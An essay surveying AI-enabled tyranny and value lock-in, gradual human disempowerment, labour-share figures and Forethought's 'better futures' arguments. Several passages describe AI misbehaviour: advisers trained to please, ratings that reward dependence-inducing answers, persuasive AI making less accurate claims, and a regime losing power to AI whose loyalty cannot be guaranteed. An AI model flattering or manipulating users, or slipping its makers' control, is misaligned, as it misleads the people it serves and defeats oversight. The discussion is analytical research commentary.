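Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that any system can pick out future rebels from a whole population. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat and the system is right 99 per cent of the time. Among a million people, it will catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag 9,999 harmless people, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flags is a threat. The police will waste time and make enemies if they pursue them all, but will miss real opponents if they raise the threshold for flagging someone.

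People also learn to avoid what the system tracks by wearing masks, using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials hide or exaggerate unrest, depending on whether their superiors want calm or vigilance. The rulers then see figures that are tidy but wrong. Facial recognition works much better when the police already know whom they want. Moscow's metro cameras helped to identify Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019.

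Iran is the most recent test. After the protests that began in 2022, its government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many went on breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, which is good evidence that the cameras did not prevent an uprising. The regime still survived, because soldiers and militias were willing to shoot protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that more than 30,000 people may have died.

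They go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare threats. A second check, as accurate as the first and independent of it, would leave 98 real threats and about 100 harmless people. A third would leave 97 real threats and about one harmless person. Human police could never thoroughly investigate 10,000 people for every hundred real opponents, but AI investigators might be able to. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, because someone who has learned to fool one may fool the others too. Still, the objection is much stronger against the systems of 2026 than against AI that could do all the work of a secret police force.

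### Goals that outlive the ruler

AI of that kind could also address the weaknesses that cameras do not. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work people can, would make it technically possible to keep a set of goals unchanged and pursue them competently for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

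For a regime to last forever, its goals have to survive. Written laws don't achieve this, because later generations reinterpret them or no longer agree on what the words meant. A regime could instead store a complete AI system that understood the founder's wishes in detail, and consult it whenever a new question arose. Digital copies don't age, and a regime can keep many. Suppose it keeps ten in different places and replaces any losses at the end of each year. If each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20, which adds up to about 1 in 100 trillion over a million years. The real risk would be higher, because a war or a saboteur might reach every site at once, but loss of information would no longer be the main threat to the regime.

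The regime also needs officials to carry out the goals. Human officials grow old, lose faith and have children with ideas of their own. AI officials could be copies of a system that the regime had already tested, and the regime could regularly compare them with the stored original and replace any that had drifted. Khrushchev could denounce Stalin because power had passed to a person with his own opinions, whereas in this system power would never pass to such a person.

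The last requirement is defence. If AI did the work of soldiers, police and engineers, a popular revolt would have little leverage. An institution stronger than all its rivals combined would not need to fear war, and it could survive natural disasters by spreading out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider what might still end it, including encountering an alien civilisation.

All of this depends on three large assumptions: that developers can build such AI, that they can make it reliably loyal, and that one institution becomes dominant, by agreement or by force. The argument is that this would be possible, with no claim that anyone is likely to do it.

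The most doubtful assumption is that the AI systems would stay loyal. Nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable AI system will keep the goals its makers intended, even for a short time. A regime that relied on imperfect systems might fall apart or lose power to its own AI, as the plotters of a coup might. Checking each new system against a stored original helps only if the original had the right goals and the checks can detect subtle differences. A ruler would also have to commit to one set of goals, knowing that any mistake in them might last as long as the regime. Some rulers would hesitate, but one who feared betrayal by every possible successor might not.

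A dictator's death would therefore matter little if the regime's goals carried on without the ruler. Mistakes are a more serious threat to the regime. Caplan points out that totalitarian leaders make especially bad ones because people are afraid to bring them bad news, as when Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI advisers would have no families to protect, so they might report more honestly, unless the ruler had them trained to please. A government with no rivals can also survive many more mistakes than Stalin's could, since it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

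### Surveillance with a good reason behind it

A regime like this can begin without a tyrant. Martin's surveillance scenario ends with a government controlling everybody, but the first measures are "genuinely necessary" to stop the kind of small group that the vulnerable world hypothesis describes.

Emergency powers tend to spread and to outlast the emergency. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for three wartime purposes. By 1950, five years after the war ended, 39 government bodies were using the records. The emergency law that Egypt imposed after President Sadat's assassination in 1981 stayed in force until 2012. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities gave each resident a coloured code on their phone that determined whether they could travel. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in 2022 officials in Henan province, who needed no new equipment to do so, apparently turned the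 codes of bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest about their savings.

However, all three measures ended. Britain abolished identity cards in 1952, after a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman and a senior judge criticised the scheme. Egypt's law lapsed after a revolution. China dropped most of its pandemic controls in December 2022, soon after protests in many cities. In each case people could still object in court, at the polls or in the street. AI surveillance might weaken the means people have used to end such measures.

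There is still a serious case for accepting some surveillance, because a tyranny may one day fall, whereas extinction is permanent. If a cheap weapon could destroy civilisation, refusing all surveillance would mean relying on every capable person to choose not to use it. Caplan accepts that if humanity really were doomed without drastic action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil, but he denies that people are good at recognising such situations. Communists and Nazis also believed they faced a grave danger that justified any sacrifice, and many problems that seemed intolerable at the time turned out to be less harmful than the attempted solutions. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he warned that turning to world government to handle catastrophic risks might lead to a greater one.

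By Caplan's rough estimates, replacing all countries with a single world government raises the probability of a thousand-year tyranny by about 25 percentage points. If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, a world government would have to remove at least 25 points of other existential risk over the same period to be worth having. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied afresh to each of the next ten centuries, which Ord does not say, the total risk would be 84 per cent. A world government that removed a third of that, or 28 points, would then be worth having. Somebody who shares David Thorstad's doubts about such figures would think it a terrible choice. Caplan's tyranny might also end after its thousand years, which would make it less bad than extinction and reduce the amount of other risk a world government would need to remove.

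Most actual proposals don't require either side to take an extreme position. Bostrom's narrower measures, such as monitoring a few suppliers, fall far short of watching everyone. Governments can give powers an expiry date, keep the data away from tax offices and political police, and let courts and opposition parties inspect the system. AI might make surveillance narrower if a system looked only for signs of a particular weapon and deleted everything else before anyone saw it. But whoever controls such a system can change what it looks for, as the officials in Henan did with the health codes.

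But narrow national measures can't stop a weapon built in another country. If the danger were real and every country had to take part, the demand for safety would push governments toward a world authority that could inspect anyone. That would remove the outside world that Caplan's hopes depend on. An agreement among many independent governments, each able to leave or to expose abuses by the others, would protect people less reliably against the weapon but much better against tyranny. Given how uncertain the weapon is, such an agreement looks like the better choice for now.

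### How likely it is

Martin rates stable, expanding totalitarianism as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, though he says these ratings rest on intuition. He notes that totalitarian states are rare, and he considers a general drift toward somewhat harsher government more likely but not existential. He makes an exception for extremely persuasive AI, which he finds hard to assess. In his example scenario, powerful interest groups use AI propaganda and people's reasonable fear of AI to persuade the public to accept an ideology and the surveillance that protects it.

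World government has never existed, and the trend has long been against it. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Caplan took the European Union as evidence that countries may gradually merge without conquest, but Britain has since left it. Writing in 2008, he also thought it highly implausible that a country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world. That judgement looks weaker today than the rest of his chapter. Rivals have mostly stayed close behind the leading AI developers so far, but if AI begins to improve itself very quickly, even a lead of a few months could be decisive.

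A single government isn't necessary either. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian powers divide the world and fight a war that none of them wins. Caplan thinks such a world could be stable too, because no official in any of the three would ever see a better life across the border. It would be less stable than a world under a single state, since one of the three powers might liberalise and make the others look bad.

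Over the next decade or two, dictatorships that are harder to protest against and last somewhat longer seem much more likely than a permanent world tyranny. They would be terrible for the people living under them, but free countries would remain to shelter exiles, develop new ideas and show that another way of life works. The danger would become existential if rulers no longer needed human soldiers and officials and no free countries remained. Even under Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, three quarters of the population were still alive after three years. A Vietnamese invasion then removed the regime, whereas a world state would have no neighbour that could invade it.

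## Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their future without a tyrant or anyone else trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. If AI could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people could put less pressure on them by refusing to take part. Humanity could then become disempowered, meaning that it would lose meaningful influence over its own future, even if everyone stayed alive and prosperous. The economy might grow throughout, unlike in Kasirzadeh's slow scenario, which ends in a collapse.

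### Why institutions have needed people

The farmers, shippers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee mostly work for money, and the buyer can pay them because somebody else needs the buyer's work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, so companies mostly produce what people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. AI might take over the new tasks too, and most people would then lose the wages that give them a say in what companies make.

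Competition could gradually reduce human influence even if no company wanted that. A company can copy a trained AI system quickly, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff that don't apply to software. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose customers to one whose managers don't. If students expect AI to do a job soon, fewer will train for it, so skilled people become scarce before AI can fully replace them.

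Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people closely direct 99 per cent of all wealth, which grows by 5 per cent a year, and leave the other 1 per cent entirely to AI, which increases it by 10 per cent a year. After about 99 years, AI directs half of all wealth. By then, the wealth that people direct has grown to about 125 times its original size, so they might not feel that they had lost anything. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

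Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this need explains much of the spread of schools and political rights. Authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they wanted a productive workforce, and this helped both become democracies about two generations later. Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, and replacing them with AI would remove that check on power even if nobody was planning a coup. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need another AI to understand it. Elections could continue, with politicians choosing among options that AI had written.

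Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideas have often spread, but a community that adopted a very destructive one tended to fail, and the idea died out with it. AI would weaken that limit because it can write, recommend and repeat ideas however badly their human believers fare. A small example, which did little harm, began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, and the posts became training data for later models. Although nobody had decided to preserve the character, other companies' models would then slip into it after a few lines of prompting.

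AI can also change people's beliefs through conversation. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, for at least two months. Those conversations moved people towards the truth, but in 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Martin considers persuasion tools unusually dangerous because they can get people to act against their own interests without payment or force, and advises developers not to train models for persuasion. Private conversations could also erode shared knowledge, because an assistant may give each person a different account that nobody else sees, whereas thousands of readers can check the same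 newspaper article and complain about its mistakes.

### How one loss leads to another

Governments can protect people by regulating companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also work against people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to sway both lawmakers and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would have similar reasons to lobby for looser rules and to promote the idea that the change is good for everyone.

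Attempts to protect people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. If people lose their wages, the government can tax AI and pay them an income, but they then depend on the government's goodwill. If AI-generated propaganda floods the public, the government can regulate AI-generated content, but this gives officials more power over what citizens believe. Voters could demand more direct control over the government, but that helps less if AI is already shaping their opinions.

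*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts with culture, because people's values determine how they govern the economy and the state. It cites the effects of social media algorithms on politics as evidence, but those effects are disputed. In large experiments during the 2020 US election, researchers changed how Facebook and Instagram chose posts for thousands of users, and after three months those users' political attitudes had barely changed. The economy seems at least as likely a starting point, since a company can adopt AI to cut costs whatever its staff believe.

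### A state that lives on AI taxes

The government of a hypothetical country raises $100 billion a year, at first including $80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending. A long general strike could leave it unable to pay its police, so ministers have to take the public seriously between elections too. Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. Three AI companies pay $30 billion each in taxes, and citizens pay $10 billion between them. The government would now lose a tenth of its income if every citizen stopped paying, and three times as much if one of the companies moved abroad.

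The government's reasons for helping its citizens also change. Suppose a school programme costs $1 billion and raises people's later earnings by $4 billion. If the government taxes that increase at 30 per cent, it gets back $1.2 billion, and the programme pays for itself. If AI reduces the increase to $400 million, the government gets back only $120 million. It may still fund the programme because voters want it, but it will lose money.

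Meanwhile, most citizens have come to live on government payments, so they have more to lose by opposing the government than it has by ignoring them. They can still vote, and a party that promised larger payments could win. But a government that lost an election might refuse to leave, and citizens would have a much harder time forcing it out if it didn't need their work, taxes or military service.

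Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which are funded mainly by sources such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, makes the same comparison and claims that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and whose citizens mainly lack a say in government. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money doesn't always have this effect. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if the state needed none of that.

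*Position* recommends that governments pass AI taxes while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. Norway's history supports acting early, while institutions are strong. The tax would give citizens income but would not restore their bargaining power. Giving people shares in AI companies might preserve more of that power, because a government that wanted to cut them off would have to seize their property rather than just stop a payment.

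### Whether to call it misuse

Humanity could lose influence without anyone intending it, which makes this a structural harm. Each step could be lawful and sensible. A hospital might let AI read scans because it misses fewer tumours, and a ministry might let it answer letters because people were waiting months for a reply. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity as a whole could lose control through many local, often rational decisions like these.

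Martin's wide definition of misuse would still include gradual loss of human influence. In "Let them Eat Cake", a very similar scenario from Martin, AI causes mass unemployment, most people live on a basic income or low-paid manual work, and some of the elite begin to question the political rights of people who contribute nothing to the economy. Grey and Segerie limit misuse to deliberate harm and treat gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk.

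The narrower definition is more useful for choosing remedies. Developers can refuse to help someone make a weapon, but refusing to help a hospital read scans would do harm and prevent very little. The advantage of the wider definition is that it treats the outcome as something people choose and could therefore avoid.

### What the figures for 2026 show

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that it had stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century, but the official measure for businesses outside farming has fallen. It was 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026), 63.9 per cent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) and 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Common Dreams'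 *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that workers' income, on a broader measure covering the whole economy, has fallen below half of GDP for the first time since 1929.

Most of the decline in labor's share of income happened before AI could do much office work. The economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg (2026), in *'I don't think there's a floor'*, that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom and came from a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and investment. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the latest drop resembles earlier ones. Part of the long decline may also reflect how income is counted. According to econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute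 about a third of the decline to business owners who take their pay as profit.

The recent drop may not be real. Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the official measure wrongly counts customs duties and similar taxes as income that companies could have paid to workers. When he excludes those taxes, which have risen sharply, he finds no decline since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He still expects AI to reduce the labour share eventually, because it can replace some workers almost completely and is quickly getting cheaper.

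One of the few direct estimates of AI's effect on the labour share comes from Europe. Minniti and colleagues, cited in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), calculate that AI may have reduced the share by between 0.09 and 0.31 percentage points, from 52 per cent. The official American labour share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000. In the third quarter of 2026, US business output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent while hours worked grew by only 0.1 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing workers, but ordinary automation would produce it too.

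Even if AI caused a large fall in workers' share of income, that would not show that humanity was losing influence, because the lost income would go to shareholders, who are also people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from both labour and capital. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how much of the most popular writing, music and video people still create.

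AI has taken over more of the work in software than in most fields. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI developers and does a growing share of their research. A skilled profession can evidently hand over much of its work within a few years. But an engineer who decides what to build and rejects bad code may have more influence than before, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of human influence. Better measures would be how often engineers understand what they approve and how often they overrule the AI.

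The best evidence about people's reliance on AI advice comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked for the exact words of romantic messages, sent them, and later regretted it, in some cases because they felt "it wasn't me".

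In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the people who leave ratings may have changed, for instance, or may have come to trust AI with more personal questions. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers use ratings to train their models, so they could be rewarding the behaviour that makes people dependent.

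The study covers one company's product, and it mostly measures the potential for harm because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. Relying on AI also doesn't always mean losing influence. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Two of them also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they describe the danger it covers as more permanent and structural than anything a single conversation can show.

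### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI does earn wages, competition between easily copied systems should keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. Presidents and chief executives would also keep their legal powers. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times as likely as all humans losing power to AI that does what its makers intended.

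This is a good argument about humanity as a whole but little comfort to most people, who own few shares and run no organizations. Even the few large owners may not control what they legally own. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King can't decide how to spend it. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But British kings knew they were losing power. Taking it from them required a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II, and the people who took it did so deliberately.

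Davidson also argues that AI could help people defend their interests. An honest AI adviser could warn voters and leaders that they were losing control, and help rival companies or countries agree on limits. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to let trustworthy AI make many decisions, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues also want AI delegates that represent individual citizens. But an AI system that faithfully serves a ministry or a company doesn't necessarily serve the public. People also may not choose honest advisers, as the ratings in Sharma's study suggest. Davidson imagines a world where most people prefer AI that plays down the danger and treat warnings from others as an attack on their status.

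Many people would probably notice what was happening. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He expects protest, political movements and sharp reversals, possibly well before AI is capable enough to justify them, because people respond to what they think is coming. There is already a sign of this in ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, which quotes US congressman Ro Khanna calling the decline in workers' share "the central economic issue of our time". Khanna wants workers to share in the gains from AI.

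Noticing a problem doesn't always lead to solving it. Governments have known about climate change for decades, but each has had reasons to leave the burden of acting to others. A country that restricted AI could likewise fall behind one that did not, and the most powerful economies might eventually be those whose citizens had the least influence. Jedlička is right that people would resist, but their success would depend on when they did, since a strike is much more effective while employers still need the strikers.

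### When the loss would be permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who hand over decisions to AI can recover their influence as long as they keep real decision rights, alternatives to the AI they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Britain, for example, is bringing its passenger railways back into public ownership about three decades after privatising them. This is possible because Parliament can still pass the law and people still know how to run trains.

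The loss would be permanent only if several conditions held at once. AI would have to do so much of the essential work, including policing and defence, that people gained nothing by refusing to cooperate. Too few people would have the skills to take over, so switching the systems off would cause famine or chaos. Voters and owners would have no legal power that worked in practice. As with a permanent tyranny, these conditions would have to hold almost everywhere. No country is close to meeting all of them today.

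An economy that no longer needs people could even drive them extinct by using up the land and energy they depend on. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, puts the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50 per cent, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. Like Davidson's much lower estimate, this is a personal judgement, and nobody has data that could settle the difference. For Critch's scenario to happen, AI would have to take over whole industries, people would have to fail to take them back, and the resulting economy would have to destroy the conditions for human life, all within a few decades.

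Davidson suggests leaving most work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. That makes sense for detailed solutions. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and they regard limits on AI's role as mostly temporary because people would profit from evading them. But some protections are easier to obtain now, while governments and companies still need citizens. Citizens can demand a share in the ownership of AI, human approval of important government decisions, and regular tests of whether essential services can run without AI.

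## Futures that look good but lose most of their value

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a "common-sense utopia" that has avoided nuclear war, engineered plagues and permanent tyranny, and where people still control their governments and machines. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this world might contain only a small fraction of the value humanity could have achieved. If nobody could improve it later, it would be a subtle failure, close to what Bostrom calls flawed realisation.

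### Surviving and flourishing

To make that claim precise, Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. The best feasible future is one as good as the top one in 10,000 of the ways things might go. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between these two outcomes. For example, a future is worth 0.1 if having it for certain is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

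Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if it does. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives the example of an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best one if humanity survives, which makes the expected value 8 per cent of the best.

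Removing every threat to survival would raise the 8 per cent to 10, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the threats to survival unchanged, would raise it to 80, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. In general, the ratio of the second gain to the first is S(1 − F) / [F(1 − S)]. With these numbers, improving the future from 10 to 12.5 per cent of the best possible would be worth as much as removing every threat to survival.

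The ratio compares the sizes of two problems, neither of which anyone could solve completely. MacAskill accepts that flourishing is probably harder to influence than survival, and concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. The 10 per cent is a personal judgement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) records that MacAskill once estimated flourishing at below 1 per cent, moved closer to 10 after hearing new arguments, and then settled on 5 to 10. With survival at 80 per cent, raising the flourishing estimate from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the ratio from about 400 to 36.

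Forethought uses the term "existential catastrophe" only for a near-total loss of value. A contented world stuck forever at 10 per cent of its potential value would therefore not count as one, although it would under Bostrom's wider definition.

### A product of many factors

The estimate is so low partly because Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value of a future may come from many factors multiplied together rather than added. A world might need happiness, freedom, variety, fair treatment of every being that can suffer, and a sensible use of resources. If these multiply, a world that does badly on one loses most of its value. For example, if four factors are at 90 per cent and one is at 10 per cent, their product is about 7 per cent, although their average is 74 per cent.

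In their simplest model, each of the five factors is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, so multiplying the five gives an average score of 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. Three quarters of futures score below 3.4 per cent, and only one in a thousand scores above about 48 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations show.

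| Assumption about the five factors | Average value of the future |
|---|---|
| Independent, each between 0 and 1, multiplied | 3% |
| Each between 0 and 1 but all five always equal, multiplied | 17% |
| Independent, each between 0.5 and 1, multiplied | 24% |
| Independent, each between 0 and 1, averaged | 50% |

The second row matters because the factors may well be correlated. A society that thinks carefully about animals may also think carefully about freedom. The third row, where one bad factor can at most halve the result, seems closer to what Moorhouse and MacAskill say about a single life. They think someone with good work, money and friends but severe depression or chronic pain may be nearer in well-being to the median person than to the people who do best. That is a large loss, but it doesn't bring the life's value close to zero.

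The number of factors is arbitrary too. With 66 instead of five, the average falls to about one part in 10^20. A forum post, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, takes this to mean that flourishing could be astronomically more important than survival. It seems at least as reasonable to take it as a reason to doubt the model. The post also objects that the model allows no negative factors, although a future could easily contain more bad than good. Allowing them wouldn't fix the model, since two negative factors would multiply to a positive. So the model explains how a future could be good in most ways and still poor overall, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

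### Wrongs that people inside a society don't see

People in a flawed world might never notice what was wrong with it. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, recalls that the Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice, even as they owned slaves and crucified people. Williams uses the term "moral catastrophe" for serious, large-scale wrongs that a society commits and for which responsibility is widespread. In Williams's account, many crusaders, inquisitors and slave-owners sincerely thought of themselves as just and honourable.

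Nearly every past society had such blind spots, so Williams expects that ours does too. Knowing about those earlier mistakes and being able to debate more freely might make us an exception, but the first generation to get everything right would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

Williams also argues from the number of possible moral mistakes. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices, such as imprisoning so many people or doing so little about world poverty, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent. Williams thinks this is too optimistic, because a full list would be longer and some of the doubts are larger than 5 per cent. Often no choice is safe, since a country might do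 a terrible wrong either by fighting too many foreign wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants.

These arguments make it likely that rich democracies are doing something seriously wrong, but they don't show that the wrong cancels most of what is good about those societies, which a subtle failure requires.

Roman slaves could object to their treatment, and some revolted. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and argued their own case, which animals can't do. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 more than 70 billion land animals a year were dying in them. If those animals suffer as they appear to, their misery might outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the same period. A richer society might stop factory farming because substitutes for meat become cheap, or it might farm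 more animals.

### Digital minds and the wrong idea of a good life

Digital minds could be in a worse position than animals. Nobody knows whether an AI system can feel anything. If some future systems can, they could greatly outnumber people, and their makers could design them never to complain. A society might own trillions of such minds and treat them as it now treats software. They might even enjoy their work, but that wouldn't settle whether their servitude was acceptable, and no strike or revolt would force people to consider the question.

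Being too generous to digital minds could also go wrong. If they could vote and copy themselves, they would soon be a majority, and people who think human values matter in themselves might consider the result a disaster. If digital minds turned out to feel nothing, a civilisation that gave up its resources to them would have benefited no one. MacAskill, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, said he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

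People could also misunderstand what makes any life go well. Philosophers disagree about whether well-being consists of pleasant experience, of getting what one wants, or of goods such as knowledge and friendship. The disagreement hardly affects policy at present, since better health and more money help on all three accounts. It would matter a great deal once a civilisation could design minds. Such a civilisation might fill its worlds with beings in constant bliss who know nothing and love nobody, which would be close to worthless to someone who values friendship and understanding. But if only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation devoted to knowledge and friendship might waste most of its potential.

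### Decisions that nobody can reverse

If a society can correct a mistake, it loses only the time the mistake lasted. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, describes how some mistakes might become permanent even without a dictator. One possible mistake is dividing up space badly. Almost all the resources humanity could ever use lie outside the solar system, and a star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever claimed one first might keep it indefinitely. First come, first served would favour whoever was strongest when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Equal shares seem fairer, though some people might waste theirs or use them cruelly.

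*How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale settlement to keep these options open. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer with Moorhouse, a reader doubts this would work, because a dominant power could ignore any treaty. Moorhouse agrees that nobody should count on binding treaties, but thinks governments have other ways to influence what happens.

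Values could also become fixed before anyone has examined them properly. An AI that might preserve a dictator's goals could also preserve a democracy's constitution. Parents might choose their children's convictions, and believers might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith. MacAskill suggests that moral progress, like scientific progress, may depend on older generations giving way to younger ones who think differently. That turnover could end if people lived much longer or designed their successors to think as they do.

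The United States came close to making a terrible value permanent in its law. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Williams notes that its supporters had an understandable motive, since it might have prevented the Civil War. Too few states ratified it, and the country abolished slavery four years later. Even if the amendment had been ratified, a later generation could have defied it, but people living under institutions enforced by AI might not be able to defy them.

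Empires and religions have risen and fallen, which gives some reason to doubt that the effects of today's choices will last forever. MacAskill replies that history could still settle into a lasting state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that history is starting to settle. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that even if a change would last, it may be impossible to tell whether it would be good. For example, people who lived forever might entrench their prejudices, or they might become far wiser than anyone who dies at 80.

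### Whether value levels off

How much a flawed but pleasant world has lost depends on how value increases with resources. On a bounded view, value has a ceiling, and each extra world adds less than the one before. On the kind of unbounded view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find most plausible, value is linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value.

On a bounded view, value has a ceiling. Suppose each flourishing solar system closes half of the remaining gap to that ceiling. One solar system then has 50 per cent of all possible value, two have 75 per cent and ten have 99.9 per cent, so the rest of the universe adds almost nothing. On a linear view, a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies.

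Moorhouse and MacAskill give illustrative scores for the same futures under three views.

| View of value | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Common-sense utopia has therefore either kept four fifths of the possible value or lost practically all of it, depending on which view is used to judge it. Averaging the scores with equal weight on each view gives about 0.53, but this assumes that the views agree on how much is at stake between extinction and the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think more is probably at stake on the unbounded view, which would lower the average.

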